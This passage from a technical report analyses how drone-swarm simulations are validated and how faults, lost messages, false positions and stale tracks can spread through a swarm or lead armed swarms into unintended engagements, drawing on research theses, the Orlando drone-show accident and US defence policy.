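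Brown and Adams therefore recommend using the count together with the total duration, and consider duration more reliable. But the total doesn't show how the blocked time was divided among the drones. Thirty minutes could be 30 seconds for each of 60 drones or 15 minutes for each of two. When a blocked drone flies home on a low battery, it also stops adding to the total, even though its task has failed. Neither measure shows how many buildings the swarm surveyed.

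A failure search that maximized the blockage count at Cassidy would tend to find loosely spaced swarms with many short waits rather than the gridlock it should find. Judging failure by completed tasks, and using blocked time to help explain the failures, would avoid this.

### The simulator against a real shift

To test the simulator against the final experiment, Brown and Adams chose the shift of 16 November 2021, when CCAST staged 91 vehicles, 81 of them drones, and deployed 74, many of them more than once. They chose it because the plan deployed as many vehicles as possible at the start, the mobile network linking them stayed up, and the logs were complete. Other shifts were short rehearsals or tests of other teams' equipment. Strong winds disrupted operations on 17 November, and the logs from the later joint shifts mixed the two teams' data.

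They placed virtual drones where the real ones had stood, removed the orders meant for ground vehicles and for virtual drones, and ran the plan 20 times. The analysis covered the first hour.

| Blockages | Real shift | Simulated mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning at the start of the mission | 31 | 38 | 9.4 |
| Lasting up to 30 seconds | 195 | 203 | 23.6 |
| Lasting from 30 seconds to 1 minute | 46 | 17 | 3.2 |

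The 46 is the 241 blockages that lasted a minute or less minus the 195 shortest. Very few blockages lasted longer than a minute, in the field or in simulation.

Brown and Adams also calculated correlations, which measure how closely two series of numbers rise and fall together, with 1 as a perfect match. The correlation was 0.82 for blockage counts and 0.996 for durations. They concluded that these results support using the simulator to compare ways of reducing congestion.

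The second correlation is less impressive than it looks. Its published degrees of freedom imply 21 pairs of numbers, but there were hundreds of blockages, so Brown and Adams appear to have sorted the durations into 21 bins and compared the totals. Nearly all the blockages were short and would have fallen into the first bin or two. If the bins were half a minute wide, the last two rows of the table followed by 19 pairs of zeros would give a correlation of about 0.99, even though the real shift had nearly three times as many blockages of 30 seconds to a minute as the average simulated run. That gap is about nine times the standard deviation between simulated runs, so chance variation in the simulator is unlikely to explain it.

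The 0.82 correlation for counts is better evidence, because it seems to compare 61 one-minute intervals and so tests when blockages happened. Much of it may still come from the surge at the start, which is expected when dozens of drones take off together. Correlation also ignores scale, so a simulator that predicted twice the real number of blockages in every minute would still score 1. Comparing the counts directly is more informative, and the real count of 31 blockages is within one standard deviation of the simulated mean of 38.

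### What the simulator left out

Printed markers and electronic devices around the town represented the enemy in the exercise. According to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, a device that stood for a bomb could disable a robot by Bluetooth when the robot came within range. CCAST's drones flew home when the defences "neutralized" them, and a mobile medic later revived them. The simulator modelled none of this. It predicted many blockages at one heavily fortified building, but the real shift had none there because the defences had already neutralized the drones that came near.

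The simulator also had no commander, and its drones received only one set of orders, at the start. In the real shift, the commander moved blocked drones to a slightly different altitude, stopped some tasks and issued new ones, mostly between 5 and 15 minutes after the start. By the fifteenth minute most of the drones were back in the launch zone. The medic then revived the neutralized ones, the team changed the batteries, and the commander sent up as many drones as possible. A second mission plan began at 54 minutes. The totals of short blockages are similar, but only the real total includes repeated launches and human help, so some of the agreement may come from errors that cancel out.

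How much a commander can help depends on workload. IEEE Spectrum reported on a later DARPA-funded study in which one person managed more than 100 air and ground vehicles. In a demanding multi-day urban experiment, controllers were overloaded only 3% of the time. But if those moments tend to come during mass launches, the commander would be least able to help when the drones most need it, and a simulation without a commander cannot test whether this happens.

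Differences between a virtual town and the real one also matter. Northrop Grumman's operator had to draw no-go zones by hand because Cassidy had trees that the team's virtual model lacked. The team's vehicles occasionally collided with their surroundings, and blockage counts and durations do not record these collisions.

The comparison gives reasonable support for using CCAST's simulator to decide whether to park drones 2 or 4 metres apart, because launch congestion is so common that even one shift contains hundreds of examples. It gives less support for using the simulator to find rare failures. A failure that happens in one shift out of a hundred had a 1% chance of appearing in the real record and about an 18% chance of appearing in at least one of the 20 simulated runs. The choice of shift also made the test easier, because it avoided network outages and the worst of the wind, when a swarm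 is more likely to fail in unusual ways.

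## How one drone's fault or false information spreads

The simulated drones that blocked one another at Cassidy had no faults. A faulty drone can do more harm, depending on how the others respond to it. It may disappear, leaving the others without its help or its reports. It may also fail only partly, for instance by losing its motors but not its radio, so that the others still respond to it as a member of the group. Even if no hardware has failed, lost or false messages can leave the drones with different versions of the shared state.

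### A drone that disappears

Swarm researchers often claim that swarms are robust because they have many spare members and no central part to lose. Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, examined this claim with failure mode and effect analysis, an engineering method for listing possible faults and working out the consequences of each. They studied a swarm of wheeled robots that stay together by radio. Each robot broadcasts its identity and a list of its neighbours, and turns back when lost connections suggest that it is leaving the group. Robots that can sense a beacon turn back more readily than the rest, and this difference moves the swarm towards the beacon, which it then surrounds.

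Winfield and Nembrini considered six faults and five group behaviours, or 30 combinations. They assumed that a fault affected only a few robots, conservatively less than 5% of the swarm. They rated total power loss the least harmful fault for the swarm, although it is the worst for the robot itself. The dead robot drops out of the radio network, and the others drive around it like any other obstacle.

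They also rated the loss of a robot's radio as minor, because the others can still detect the robot with their avoidance sensors when it wanders off. The same fault could be a collision hazard for CCAST's drones, which relied on GPS to keep clear of one another outdoors. If one of them stopped reporting its position, the others could not detect it in time to dodge.

Software also has to decide when to treat a silent neighbour as gone. If it deletes a neighbour after one second without a message, a brief radio fade will make it delete healthy drones. If it waits 30 seconds, it may keep moving a crashed drone's estimated position forward by dead reckoning, for 540 metres at the Camp Roberts cruising speed, and the other drones will steer to avoid a drone that isn't there.

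### A drone that fails but stays in the group

Only 6 of the 30 combinations were serious. Another 9 had minor effects, and 15 had none. In all six serious cases, a robot stayed in place but kept communicating. Its neighbours still counted it as a member and turned back to stay with it, so it could hold the whole swarm in place. Three of these cases came from failed motors. The other three came from a control system failure that left the robot stationary or turning on the spot, a failure Winfield and Nembrini considered unlikely.

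Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested this effect on ten small wheeled robots called e-pucks, which used infrared light instead of radio to stay together. After 2.5 seconds without needing to avoid anything, a robot turned towards the centre of the infrared signals around it. No robot could sense the direction of the beacon, but robots with a clear view of it kept slightly farther from their neighbours than robots in the shadow of others, and this difference moved the group towards the beacon. The group needed at least five working robots to make progress.

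Bjerknes and Winfield disabled one or two robots and measured how long the rest took to get clear of them. They ran each case ten times.

| Fault | Mean time to get clear | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None (time to travel the same distance) | 328 s | 174 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s | 172 s |
| One robot with failed motors only | 879 s | 417 s |
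| Two robots with failed motors only | 1,279 s | not given |

One dead robot added about a minute, well within the variation between runs. One robot with failed motors nearly tripled the time, because it still gave off infrared light and its neighbours kept turning towards it. With two such robots, the swarm broke down completely in four of the ten runs. In the other six, it reached the beacon but left as many as three healthy robots behind. The mean time of 1,279 seconds presumably covers only those six runs, so it understates the damage.

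Because a quadcopter with dead motors falls out of the sky, the equivalent anchor for an aerial swarm is a drone that keeps flying and reporting but no longer pursues the mission. In the Naval Postgraduate School's leader-follower behaviour, for example, if the leader's mission software froze and left it circling over one spot, the others would circle with it. This case is hypothetical, but it requires only one faulty drone.

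Drones could limit the spread by identifying faulty neighbours and ignoring them, which Winfield and Nembrini compared to an immune response. Faulty drones are hard to detect, however. Shefi et al. explain that a robot could use its own speed and heading to work out which neighbours have stopped, but robots' estimates of their own motion are prone to error. A drone waiting for another to pass would also look faulty, and if the others ignored it, the swarm would lose a working drone. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes dealing with gradual faults before they hinder the swarm, which worked at least as well as reacting afterwards in almost all the cases tested.

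### Why a larger swarm may be less reliable

Suppose each drone has a 0.95 probability of staying fault-free throughout a mission, independently of the others. The probability that all *N* drones stay fault-free is 0.95ᴺ, which is 0.60 for 10 drones and 0.08 for 50. A large swarm will therefore almost always have at least one faulty drone, and its reliability depends on how many faulty drones it can tolerate.

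| The mission succeeds if | 10 drones | 50 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Every drone is sound | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| At most one drone is faulty | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| At most 10% of the drones are faulty | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Adding drones helps only if the swarm can tolerate more faulty drones as it grows. If one faulty drone can anchor the swarm and stop it, each added drone makes the swarm less reliable because it is another drone that could fail.

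Winfield and Nembrini expressed this in a formula for the swarm's reliability, *R*:

*R* = (1 − *p*₁)ᴺ − *p*₆ᴺ

Here *p*₁ is the probability that a robot's motors fail while the rest of it works, and *p*₆ is the probability that it fails completely. The swarm fails if any robot has the motor fault or if all of them fail completely. With *p*₁ at 0.001 and *p*₆ at 0.1, reliability peaks at three or four robots and falls to 0.78 at 250, even though complete failures are 100 times as likely as motor failures. Winfield and Nembrini attached a "clear health warning" to this finding. The formula treats a single robot with failed motors as fatal to the swarm, although their simulations suggested that a swarm can sometimes pull free of it. It also assumes that one surviving robot can do the work of the whole swarm.

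Bjerknes and Winfield used a more realistic model, in which the swarm needs at least *k* of its *N* robots to be working:

*P* = Σ C(*N*, *i*) *r*ⁱ (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *i* = *N*

- C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* robots out of *N*.
- *r* is the probability that one robot is still working after time *t*. It equals exp(−*t*/*M*), where *M* is the average time before a robot fails.
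- *M* is 8 hours, a figure from an earlier study of 13 robots by other manufacturers.
- *k* is 90% of *N*, because the ten e-pucks always recovered from one motor failure but not from two.
- *t* is the time the swarm takes to get clear of a failed robot.

Size is a disadvantage because *t* grows with the swarm. A larger swarm of this kind is wider, so it has farther to go to leave a failed robot behind, and it also moves more slowly. Its diameter grows with the square root of *N* and its speed falls by the same factor, so *t* is proportional to *N*. In the single-failure trials, *t* was 879 seconds for ten robots, or 87.9 seconds per robot.

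For 40 robots, *t* is therefore about 59 minutes. Each robot has an 88.5% chance of lasting that long, and the chance that at least 36 of them do is only about 0.5. Twenty robots have a reliability of about 0.9. If each robot lasted three times as long, 24 hours on average, 70 robots could reach that same reliability.

These numbers are not limits for drone swarms, because the model assumes that every failure is the anchoring kind and applies a 10% tolerance, measured on ten robots, to groups of up to a hundred. More generally, a swarm that recovers more slowly as it grows will at some size suffer new failures faster than it can recover from old ones.

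### Conflicting assignments after lost messages

Drones can also mislead one another even when all their parts work. Suppose drone A is flying at 100 metres and drone B is directly above it at 115. Both are ordered to descend by 15 metres, but a radio fade keeps the order from reaching A. B descends to 100 metres, where A still is. B's version of the shared state now has A at 85 metres, while A's still has B at 115. Position reports might reveal the conflict, but the same fade may block them too.

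Lost messages can also disrupt how drones divide tasks. In a common method, drones bid for each task and the nearest one takes it. If the nearest drone's bid fails to reach another drone, both may go. *Swarm Relays* uses distance to the target in this way and acknowledges that extreme message loss could lead the algorithm to elect more than one robot. The opposite error, in which no drone goes, is harder to notice. If a drone wins a task and then crashes, the others may keep its winning bid on record and leave the task to it.

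Even a modest rate of message loss matters in a large swarm. If each of 50 drones has a 10% chance of missing a broadcast, the chance that all of them receive it is about 0.5%. Sending it three times raises that chance to 95%, and sending it five times raises it to 99.95%. These figures hold only if the losses are independent, and a drone behind a building may miss all five broadcasts. A simulator's radio model therefore strongly affects how often conflicting assignments appear.

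*Consensus-based data sharing for large-scale aerial swarm coordination in lossy communications environments* (Davis, Chung and colleagues, 2016) addresses this problem with two algorithms for exchanging information reliably throughout a large swarm. The team, at the Naval Postgraduate School, tried both in simulation and in live flight. Both algorithms use consensus, meaning that drones aim to agree on shared information before they coordinate their behaviour.

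A simple consensus protocol might give each order a version number. Drones would relay the newest version to their neighbours so that it could reach drones outside the sender's range. Each drone would also report which version it held and keep a list of the others' confirmations. No drone would act on the order until every drone had confirmed it. In the example, B would stay at 115 metres until it had A's confirmation.

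Consensus takes time and radio traffic, and a single crashed drone could keep the rest waiting indefinitely. The protocol therefore needs a rule for removing silent members, but this rule can also remove a healthy drone whose radio signal fades temporarily. When the radio links between two halves of a swarm fail, as nearly happened between the airborne and grounded aircraft at Camp Roberts, neither half can tell whether the other is still following the old order. Each half must either wait or act without full agreement. *Adaptive Data Sharing Algorithm for Aerial Swarm Coordination* (2019) still describes restricted communications as a significant influence on how well swarms coordinate.

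No protocol can remove the uncertainty if messages can be lost. The sender of the last message has no confirmation that it arrived, and adding a confirmation only creates a new last message with the same problem. Designers can instead arrange changes so that stopping halfway is safe. For example, B could wait until A reports reaching 85 metres. If that report is lost, B stays where it is, which wastes time but keeps the drones apart.

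### A false position in an area-coverage algorithm

Consensus can spread a false report as reliably as a true one. In *Breaking the Formation*, Ranganathan, Belfki and Closas studied how false positions affect drones that divide an area equally for surveillance. Each drone covers its Voronoi cell, which is the ground closer to it than to any other drone. In each round, the drones broadcast their positions, calculate their cells and fly to the centres of those cells. This procedure, called Lloyd's algorithm, repeats until the cells are nearly equal in area.

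The spread of an error is easy to follow in one dimension. Four drones are watching a road 1,200 metres long. They hover at 150, 450, 750 and 1,050 metres, so each covers 300 metres and none needs to move. For one round, the satellite-navigation receiver on drone 2 gives a position 200 metres too far along the road.

| Position along the road (m) | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Drone 3 | Drone 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
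| True position at the start | 150 | 450 | 750 | 1,050 |
| Position broadcast in round 1 | 150 | 650 | 750 | 1,050 |
| True position after round 1 | 200 | 350 | 800 | 1,050 |
| True position after round 2 | 137.5 | 425 | 750 | 1,062.5 |

Drones 1 and 3 move because the boundaries of their cells depend on drone 2's false report. Drone 2 calculates that it should be at 550 metres and flies back 100 metres to get there, but ends up at 350 because its position reading is wrong. Its receiver then recovers, and all the reports in round 2 are true. Drone 4's cell never bordered drone 2's, but drone 4 now moves because drone 3 has moved. After two rounds the drones have flown 400 metres in total, although they did not need to fly at all.

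On a road, the drones will eventually return to equal spacing after a temporary error. Over a two-dimensional area, the error may have a permanent effect, because Lloyd's algorithm can settle into more than one arrangement. Ranganathan and colleagues found that the final cells could differ even when the false positions lasted only part of a run, and they warn that this could leave blind spots.

Ranganathan and colleagues tried false positions that were fixed, random or slightly offset from the true one, each lasting one, two or three rounds. For each starting arrangement, they ran 75 simulations, varying the affected drone and the false position. In the worst cases, the swarm took about three times as many rounds to settle, even when the error lasted only one round, and the drones flew about five times as far. Small offsets did less damage and never more than doubled the distance. These results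 are for the most sensitive starting arrangements, and the simulated drones had no advanced defences against false signals. The researchers did not measure collisions, but they note that drones without separate collision avoidance might hit one another.

In some runs, the false positions made the swarm settle sooner because they happened to push it out of a starting arrangement that was slow to settle. A search that scored runs only by settling time would discard these runs, even though some might end with poor coverage.

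The failure check also needs the drones' true positions. If drone 2's 200-metre error were permanent, the four drones would eventually report perfect spacing again, but drone 2 would actually be at 250 metres, outside the 300-to-600-metre stretch it was meant to watch. A check that used only the shared state would miss this error.

### One wrong configuration across a fleet

The drones in a light show fly preplanned paths, so they are not a swarm in the strict sense, and a fault in one drone tends to stay with that drone. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2025) reported on a show drone that climbed out of formation to 196 metres. Vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted its altitude estimate. The estimate showed the drone descending, so its software applied more thrust. The motors cut out automatically once the drone was beyond its geofence, the virtual boundary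 of the permitted flight area, and it fell into a hedge 50 metres outside the area kept clear of people. In a swarm whose drones set their altitudes using one another's reports, the same false estimate could have moved other drones too.

Mistakes in the shared plan, however, can affect many drones at once. On 21 December 2024, a company called Sky Elements was flying a holiday show with a fleet of 500 drones over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, when several collided shortly after takeoff. One of them, weighing about a kilogram, hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final report in September 2026. According to a local news account, WFTV's *NTSB* (2026), the investigators found these errors:

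- The centre of the show in the software was about 5 metres from its intended position, so the system assigned drones to the wrong flight paths.
- The heading was wrong by about 7 degrees. The misalignment moved the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators.
- When the crew adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the update.
- The company had changed its standard geofence buffer from 5 metres to 1 metre 12 days earlier, but the pilot's laptop still had the old setting.

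The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to centre the show correctly over the launch site. An error that shifts every drone's path equally can bring the formation closer to the crowd, but it cannot make the drones collide, because the distances between them stay the same. The collisions required a mismatch, such as the one between the drones' planned and actual positions on the ground, which made several drones cross paths during takeoff. Each was following its instructions, and most could probably have flown the same path safely alone.

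The crew had warnings before takeoff. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five drones did not accept the launch data at first. The crew restarted the whole fleet. All but two drones then showed green, and the crew removed those two from the show. It is unclear whether they were the two that had missed the update. The green status evidently did not confirm that the rest had the right flight paths, since the operator later found that the file containing the final paths had not been sent.

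The pilot lost control of 43 drones but let the others finish, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). He told investigators that intervening could have created more hazards. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, later suspended a pilot's licence over safety violations at the show. Sky Elements now requires two certified pilots at every show, independent checks of the settings, and larger safety zones.

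The accident also shows the risk of assuming, as the reliability calculations above do, that drones fail independently. The drones had the wrong paths, which better motors would not have fixed. Testers need to simulate the settings actually loaded on the drones, as well as cases where some drones have an older version, because simulating the intended plan would not have revealed the problem.

Testing the effects of outdated drones is fairly easy in a show. There are 124,750 ways to choose two outdated drones from 500, but the paths are fixed, so a computer can check each drone's old path against the others' new ones without simulating every combination. In a swarm, an outdated drone changes how its neighbours fly, and the result may depend on when each message arrives. Testers therefore have to simulate the interactions, which is one reason researchers have automated the search for errors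 that spread.

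## Simulated battles between swarms and unintended engagements

In an armed swarm, a false position or an outdated order can lead a drone to attack the wrong person or object. The US military calls this an unintended engagement. Researchers have simulated battles between swarms for more than a decade, and teams have flown mock battles with real aircraft. Most of this work measured which side won, so it provides little evidence about whether a swarm would hit something it shouldn't.

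### The US definition

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets". The definition also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

The definition of an unintended engagement depends on what the humans intended, so one can happen without any malfunction. Shooting down a member of the same swarm is an unintended engagement, and, on a natural reading, destroying an enemy truck after the commander has called off the attack is one too. Two drones that hit the same approved truck have only wasted a weapon, unless the second explosion causes excessive damage nearby. A simulation therefore has to record what the operators intended as well as what each drone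 hit.

The directive requires testing to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior" but doesn't prescribe a method. It calls for simulation and other automated tools "whenever feasible" when software changes after a weapon's initial operational tests. The aim is to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still completing the mission. The directive leaves the minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to be set separately.

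This version was still in force in June 2026, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). That month the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defense secretary, 90 days to update it, with annual reviews afterwards. A client alert from the law firm Crowell, *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026), dates the memorandum to 5 June, which puts the deadline at 3 September, and suggests that the update could change policy substantially. It is unclear whether the department has issued the new version, which may word the definition differently.

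### How a simulated engagement works

Swarm battles usually run as agent-based simulations. Each drone is a separate agent that follows its own rules, and the course of the battle results from their interactions. A typical model repeats six steps:

1. **Detection.** The simulator works out what each drone can sense. The simplest model is a "cookie cutter", which detects everything inside a fixed radius and nothing outside it.
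2. **Track sharing.** The drone broadcasts a track for each object it has detected, giving the object's estimated position, motion and identity. Other drones can then pursue objects they have never seen.
3. **Target assignment.** A rule matches drones to tracks, for instance by sending the nearest one. It may also limit how many drones can go after the same target.
4. **Engagement rule.** The drone checks whether it may fire. The rule might require a hostile label and a target within weapon range.
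5. **Probability of kill.** The simulator draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the probability of kill is 0.3, any number below 0.3 destroys the target.
6. **Removal.** The simulator deletes the destroyed drone, and the survivors have to take over its tasks.

The numbers in these steps affect one another. With a probability of kill of 0.3, one drone firing once destroys its target 30% of the time. Three drones firing once each raise the chance to 66%, and six raise it to 88%. The last three drones add much less than the first three, so they might be more useful elsewhere.

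A simulator can also hide a problem by deleting a destroyed target from every drone's picture at the same moment. A real swarm has to share this update by radio, and until it arrives, some drones will keep flying towards a target that no longer exists.

### Two Naval Postgraduate School theses

In *UAV Swarm Tactics*, Gaertner (2013) simulated a battle between two swarms of 50 identical fixed-wing drones. His adviser was Timothy Chung, who later managed OFFSET. The arena was 10 kilometres square and 4 kilometres high, with a blue base and a red base on opposite sides. All the drones began the battle in the air. They could shoot down enemy drones or destroy the enemy base by crashing into it. A side won by destroying either the enemy base or all the enemy drones.

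Each drone followed a few simple rules, such as staying near its teammates, avoiding collisions with them and helping them in a fight. The chance of a hit depended on the direction of the attack. The model aircraft had an area of 18.75 square metres seen from above or below, 7 from the nose or tail, and 3.56 from the side. An attacker above its target had more than five times as much area to aim at as one beside it.

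Gaertner varied 12 factors using a statistical design, much as Gulosh later did with the Marine company. They included how strongly each swarm preferred attacking to defending, the maximum number of drones per target, and how far from the opposing base a swarm began to converge on it. He also varied the blue swarm's starting positions with a beta distribution, a probability curve that could be adjusted to spread the drones evenly, mass them in the centre, or put most of them on one or both flanks.

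Gaertner then used logistic regression to estimate how each factor changed blue's probability of winning. All the factors had some effect, but each side's preference for attack or defence mattered most. His analysis suggested that even a smaller swarm could destroy the opposing base by concentrating its forces and attacking aggressively. It would suffer heavy losses, which he thought might be acceptable if the drones were cheap enough.

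A separate Markov model, in which the chance of each next event depends only on the current state of the battle, gave similar results. Gaertner first modelled a duel between two drones, then used the duel's results in a model of the whole fight. He considered the agreement a reasonable verification of both models. The agreement is weaker evidence about real combat, since both models describe the same idealized battle between two sides.

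The other thesis, Padgett's *Defensive Swarm* (2017), simulated attacks on a remote base by snipers, mortars and enemy drones. The defending swarm had "seekers" to find the attackers and armed "bombers" to engage them. Padgett compared passive, random and grid patrols, and tried keeping the bombers dispersed, in the centre or on the ground.

The swarm could deter 95% of attackers if each drone had to cover no more than 0.18 square miles (about 0.47 square kilometres) and at least 40% of the drones were armed. Protecting everything within a mile of a base would therefore take 18 drones, at least 8 of them armed. These figures are for the simulated terrain and attackers, and a real base might need more drones.

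### Live mock battles and SCRIMMAGE

The Naval Postgraduate School and the Georgia Tech Research Institute have tested competing swarm tactics in a mock air battle. Defense Daily reported that on 9 February each team used its own algorithms to control ten foam Zephyr aircraft over Camp Roberts. The battle took place in 2017, because the report mentions that three Navy jets released 103 small Perdix drones the previous October, and that test was in 2016.

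The drones carried no weapons. Each tried to get behind an opponent, and an "arbitrator" decided whether the attack had succeeded. Defense Daily does not describe the arbitrator, but software can decide this from the two aircraft's positions and headings. The School's swarm won. The organizers had planned 50 drones a side but reduced the number because bad weather was approaching.

This may not have been the first such battle. A Navy official said it was believed to be the first of its kind, but the School's own news item dates a ten-against-ten flight to November 2016. The earlier flight may have been a rehearsal, or one of the dates may be wrong.

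The Naval Academy won the service academies' contest in April 2017, DARPA's Service Academies Swarm Challenge, which also took place at Camp Roberts. Teams from the Military, Naval and Air Force academies could each field up to 25 drones, a mix of fixed-wing aircraft and quadcopters. They scored points by tagging opposing drones with virtual weapons, landing on the other team's ground target and keeping their own drones in the air.

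Mock battles expose swarm software to real wind, radio links and GPS errors. They could also reveal unintended engagements safely if the arbitrator counted simulated shots at teammates, but Defense Daily did not mention such a count. Like other field tests, mock battles are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times.

The Georgia Tech Research Institute developed SCRIMMAGE (Simulating Collaborative Robots in a Massive Multi-Agent Game Environment), an open-source simulator for large groups of robots. Testers build each simulation from plugins, separate modules for functions such as motion, sensing, communications, decisions and scoring. They can replace a simple flight model with a detailed one without rewriting the tactics, then run large batches of battles with different settings.

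The same design would let testers study unintended engagements. For example, one plugin could put civilian traffic on the roads, and another could mislabel one object in a hundred. Testers would still need field data to choose a realistic error rate.

### How interaction could cause an unintended engagement

An armed swarm could attack the wrong target in several ways without any drone breaking its own rules. The cases below are all hypothetical.

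Two drones see the same enemy truck, but their GPS errors make them report positions 10 metres apart. If the software merges only reports within 5 metres of each other, the swarm's shared state will contain duplicate tracks for the truck. A limit of two drones per target then allows four to attack. The first pair destroys the truck and closes one track. The other track stays open, so the second pair may strike people who have come to help the wounded. Increasing the merging distance can cause the opposite error. If a bus is parked 10 metres from the truck, the software may treat them as one vehicle and give the bus the truck's hostile label.

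**A friendly drone that loses contact.** Suppose a swarm recognizes its members by their position reports. When one drone's radio fails, it follows a common safety procedure and flies home. The drones guarding the base see an aircraft that isn't reporting its position and is heading straight for them. If their rule is to attack unidentified aircraft approaching the base, they will shoot it down, even though both rules are sensible on their own. The drone with the broken radio is also a danger to its teammates, because it can no longer recognize them.

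An operator calls off an attack by ten drones, and each drone has a 10% chance of missing the message. If the losses are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one drone doesn't receive it. That drone may continue the attack and rebroadcast the original order to the others. If they deleted the order when it was cancelled and kept no record of the cancellation, they may accept it as a new one. To prevent this, each drone that receives the cancellation should keep a record of it.

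Consensus on shared state can prevent conflicts over new orders but is less useful for cancelling an attack. A swarm can safely wait for every drone to confirm an order to attack, but an attack would continue while the swarm waited for every drone to confirm a cancellation. A safer design makes permission to attack expire after, say, 20 seconds unless the operator renews it, though an enemy could then stop the swarm from fighting by jamming its radios.

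**A stale track.** In this example, an operator approves a strike on one truck, but the swarm hits another. Positions are in metres along a straight road.

| Time | Event | Approved truck's true position | Position in the shared state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The operator approves a strike on a military truck driving east at 10 m/s. Drone A has it in view and takes the task. | 0 m | 0 m |
| 10 s | The truck goes behind some buildings, and A loses sight of it. | 100 m | 100 m |
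| 15 s | The truck turns into a yard beside the road and stops. | 150 m | 150 m |
| 20 s | A gives up the task because its battery is low. Drone C relays the track, using dead reckoning to update the position and marking it with the current time. | 150 m | 200 m |
| 21 s | Drone B takes the task. It rejects tracks more than 5 seconds old, but this one appears to be 1 second old. | 150 m | 210 m |
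| 40 s | B looks for a truck within 50 metres of the predicted position. It finds a delivery truck at 420 metres, also heading east, and attacks. | 150 m | 400 m |

When B accepted the task, the last sighting of the military truck was 11 seconds old. By the time B attacked, it was 30 seconds old and the predicted position was wrong by 250 metres. A test of B alone would probably give it an old track with the correct time, and B would reject it. C's estimate would also have been accurate if the truck had kept going. The failure occurred because C labelled the track with the time it made the estimate, but B treated that as the time of the last sighting. Sending both times would have prevented this attack.

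Human approval did not prevent it, although the operator had chosen one particular truck. Under the directive, this swarm could count as semi-autonomous, a category for weapons meant to engage only targets an operator has selected. Such weapons don't need the senior review required for many autonomous ones, but they must undergo the same testing for emergent behaviour. The directive also requires a weapon to stop or ask the operator if it cannot complete an engagement within its limits of time and area, but B's data did not indicate that this condition applied.

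This failure could be rare because it needs five events in the same mission: the truck disappears from view, it then turns off the road, the task changes hands, C relays the track, and a similar vehicle is near the predicted position. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance, all five would occur in only one mission in 100,000, so ordinary repeated simulation could easily miss the failure.

### What the battle simulations leave out

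The stale-track failure could not have occurred in Gaertner's simulation. Communications were perfect, drones always recognized friends and enemies correctly, and there were no civilians. The drones fought until they were shot down or one side won, so no commander could call off an attack. These simplifications made sense for a study of tactics, but they made unintended engagements almost impossible.

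They also affect how far to trust the thesis's advice. Aggressive swarms did well in a model where the main drawback of aggression was losing drones. In a city, a drone that attacks more readily may also hit more of the wrong targets, which a model without such targets cannot capture. The problem could be worse for tactics produced by evolution or learning, because those methods select for whatever raises the score.

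Padgett's thesis has a similar gap. Its agents include an operator, a base, a command centre, drones and several kinds of attacker, but no civilians. The thesis discusses ethical and safety concerns about flying grenades overhead, but its main measure is the percentage of enemies stopped, so a swarm that attacked everyone near the base could score very well.

Even a low rate of misidentification can cause many unintended engagements when most people near a base are harmless. Suppose 1,000 people approach, and 10 of them are attackers. The swarm stops 95% of the attackers but mistakes 1% of the other 990 for enemies. On average, it would engage 9.5 attackers and 9.9 harmless people. More than half of its engagements would be unintended, despite its 95% success rate against attackers.

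Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, described a standard closer to the directive's definition. AP reported that he told a conference in 2026 that people need confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". Win rates and casualty counts cannot provide that confidence unless they separate intended from unintended targets.

There is very little public evidence that swarm simulations have found unintended engagements. Neither thesis's summary of findings reports one, and the published accounts of the mock battles report scores but not identification errors. Military testers may have found cases that remain classified. The public record therefore cannot show how often such failures occur, or whether simulation is good at finding them.

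To look for unintended engagements, a simulation would need people and objects that the swarm should not attack, along with mistaken identities, lost messages and cancelled orders. The failure check could then use the true identity of each object hit to determine whether it was one of the operator's approved targets at that moment. In the stale-track example, the check would flag the hit on the delivery truck immediately, even though the shared state recorded a successful strike.

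Excessive collateral damage is harder to check automatically, because what counts as excessive depends on the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. A program can count the civilians within a weapon's blast radius, but a person may need to review the run to decide whether the attack was acceptable.

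## Enumerating small scenarios with naval behaviour models

Random simulation could easily miss a failure as rare as the stale-track attack. Listing every possible sequence of events avoids that problem because the list includes rare sequences as well as common ones. Monterey Phoenix, a language from the Naval Postgraduate School, produces such lists. Its models contain only rules for what each participant may do, with no flight software or virtual town, so engineers can use them before anyone has programmed the drones.

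### How the language works

The computer scientist Mikhail Auguston developed Monterey Phoenix. *Behavior models for software architecture* (Auguston, 2014) defines a system's behaviour as a set of events with two relations between them, precedence and inclusion. For example, sending a message precedes receiving it, and a mission includes taking off. The modeller writes separate rules for each actor, such as the drones, their operator and their surroundings, then adds rules for how they affect one another. Monterey Phoenix generates every trace, meaning every set of events and orderings that the rules allow.

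Some rules contain loops that could repeat forever, so the user sets a scope, the maximum number of times any loop may run. The number of drones is usually set by a loop too, so scope 2 allows up to two drones, each making up to two rounds of its search. The Naval Postgraduate School guarantees that the list of scenarios is complete up to the chosen scope. A web version of the tool has been open to the public since 2021 (Hoag, 2021, *Intuitive, NPS-Developed Behavior Analysis Tool Now Accessible to the Public*).

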